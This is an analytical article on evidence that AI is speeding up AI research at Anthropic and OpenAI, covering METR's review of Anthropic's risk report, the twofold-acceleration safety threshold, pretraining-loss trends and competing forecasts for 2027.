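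The meaning of such answers is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. On a strict reading, the AI would have to be as valuable to Anthropic as having every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered a gain that large very unlikely. Employees who answer a poll may instead be thinking of the tasks where AI helps most.

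### How much of the work Claude does

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index that measures how much of its research work AI does. According to Globaia, a site that charts the company's figures, Anthropic divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and had Claude rate each kind monthly from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). Claude "leads" work when it takes a high-level request and does most of the task, and a person approves the result. The share of work that Claude leads rose from 1% in March to 12% in May and 26% in August, but no part of the work was fully automated.

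Claude's ratings matched staff ratings exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two employees who rated the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time. The scale is therefore rough, and a one-level error can change whether a task counts as led by Claude.

The index measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. Suppose the 26% is a share of working time. If that work now took no time and nothing else changed, research would go 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would also have to make the remaining work about 1.5 times as fast. That is possible, because AI collaborates on most of that work. But Epoch AI's own map of research work shows that people still make the main decisions about what to work on, how to divide compute and what to release.

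OpenAI aims to build a model that can advance deep learning research by March 2028 and says it is "making strong progress", according to The Indian Express. This target doesn't measure how much AI has sped up the company's work so far.

### From "not yet twice" to "about twice"

Anthropic's public estimates were cautious until late 2026. In its August Risk Report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). It was less confident in this estimate than before because its most concrete tests had become too easy to show further improvement. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more, according to Zvi.

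METR read the private version of the August report and found its claims less certain than those in the public one. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's private central estimate was an acceleration factor just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. The public claim and METR's later estimate were therefore closer than they appeared.

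The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. Under the July 2026 version, meeting the threshold requires that the company observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that AI is plausibly the cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who didn't work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic already has, based on METR's findings (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Separately, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the policy's early-warning threshold, but agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

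### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, and compute and staff numbers. It also interviewed about 15 employees but didn't test the unreleased models itself. It dated each model by when most employees could use it, which is a more accurate guide than the public release date to when the model could begin to help with research.

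Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 points a year since. METR's interval for this speedup, 1.5 to 2.8 times, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of the versions it tried fitted the data about equally well.

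The estimate also depends on the choice of models, falling to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic may have been behind its competitors in 2025, so that part of its later gain was catching up, in which case 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, which would have inflated those models' scores and made 1.4 too low.

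METR's conclusion that the pace had roughly doubled also relied on interviews and on data it couldn't publish, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. METR had previously considered a large acceleration unlikely because research gets harder and depends on growing compute.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than the pace of progress. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible, and it subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in pace, measured on a logarithmic scale, it speeds progress up by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. METR thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the most important factor.

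Outsiders can't check the estimate of AI's share. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* reports that Anthropic removed the breakdown of progress by compute, data and algorithms, along with forecasts for future models and the analysis of several bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement for the most important part of the argument.

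### Reasoning training or something else

Reasoning training could speed up progress directly, by making models better, or indirectly, by making them better research assistants. Only the indirect effect is part of the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. None of these measurements compares research assisted by reasoning models with research assisted by equally large models without the training, so they don't measure how much of the help depends on it. Reasoning training improves planning, checking results and recovering from errors, all of which coding agents need to do, but the agents also need tools that run code and manage files.

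The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist thinks the direct effect might explain much of what METR found. A November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that the acceleration of 2024 was mainly OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025. On this account, each company sped up once, by about twofold. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents were still weak at the time. Anthropic's acceleration could therefore also have come from large-scale reasoning training, a year later.

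This explanation fits METR's view that causes other than AI assistance were important in late 2025. METR's finding about compute doesn't rule it out, because a company can move compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning without increasing the total faster. The main evidence against it is METR's judgement that AI assistance accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. METR saw how Anthropic divided its compute, but readers of the public version can't use that information to test the explanation.

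Model size is another possible cause. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests Claude Mythos Preview made such a large jump because it belonged to a new tier of larger models, in which case progress might slow again. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also matched the data quite well. METR thought the newest internal models made a lasting change more likely than a jump alone.

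OpenAI's data separate base models from reasoning training more clearly. In November 2026, it published the log-perplexity of 13 base models on a fixed set of its own code. Lower log-perplexity means a model predicts text better after pre-training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, a fall of 0.156 means the model gives the correct next token a probability about 17% higher on average.

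The slow period suggests that reasoning training had a large direct effect. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored almost the same, although OpenAI released them nearly three years apart. That would mean most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from reasoning and other post-training. But the graph may exaggerate this effect. Toby Ord suspects its shape comes from how OpenAI made the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little test data.

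The fast period has a different cause, since base-model scores don't include the direct effect of reasoning training. AI assistance with pre-training research might have contributed. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) prefers the simpler explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research at once, and had spare compute for larger runs. That would make much of the improvement a delayed one-time gain. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but any argument that AI caused the acceleration has to account for this explanation.

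### Whether the loop can sustain itself

METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Finding no bottleneck doesn't show that each improvement in AI will speed up research enough to make the next one come sooner.

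Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought examines one reason reasoning models might not speed up AI research. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his invented example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If a company credits its researchers with the full fourfold gain, it overlooks the larger runs that made most of that gain possible. If AI improved AI research in a feedback loop with no growth in compute, progress would be slower than the company would expect from its records.

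*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) concludes that the effect is probably small if companies measure algorithmic progress every few months. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it grows by a factor of 1.4 in three months. If the benefit in Davidson's example rises steadily with scale, the larger runs add only about 4% to it. This conclusion depends on his guess about how companies keep their records, and he wants them to publish the data needed to check it.

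Sceptics also doubt that the gains reach real work or that AI research caused them. Ramez Naam's estimates from OpenAI's internal tasks showed much slower growth between June and October 2026 than benchmarks did, which is hard to reconcile with a strong feedback loop at that company. If the economists Imas and Garicano are right that spending and other inputs caused much of the recent acceleration, progress can keep accelerating only if companies increase those inputs ever faster. METR's finding that training compute grew no faster than before is evidence against part of this explanation at Anthropic, but it doesn't cover spending on staff or data.

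Forecasts for 2027 depend heavily on whether AI progress stays at its current pace or keeps accelerating. If Anthropic's doubled pace holds, the year will bring as much progress as two years at the old rate. If AI speeds up research that produces better AI, which then speeds up research further, the AI Futures Project's model gives four to five years of progress, according to Globaia. After METR's assessment, all six of the project's forecasters expected an AI to surpass the best human AI researchers at some point in 2027. Three months earlier, even the most optimistic of them had given less than a 4% chance of a pace as fast as the one METR reported.

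Three writers at Scheme replied that a one-time change of pace fits METR's data as well as a feedback loop does. If the change came from one larger training run and the true speed-up is only 1.2 to 1.5 times, they expect superintelligence around 2030 instead of 2027.

It may take a long time to find out who is right. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's index would rise by 14.5 points in six months. If the pace were instead growing steadily towards 58 points a year, it would rise by about 17. That difference of under 3 points is small compared with the usual uncertainty in a single model's score. After a full year the gap would be about 13 points, large enough to notice if Anthropic still let outsiders see the scores of its unreleased models.
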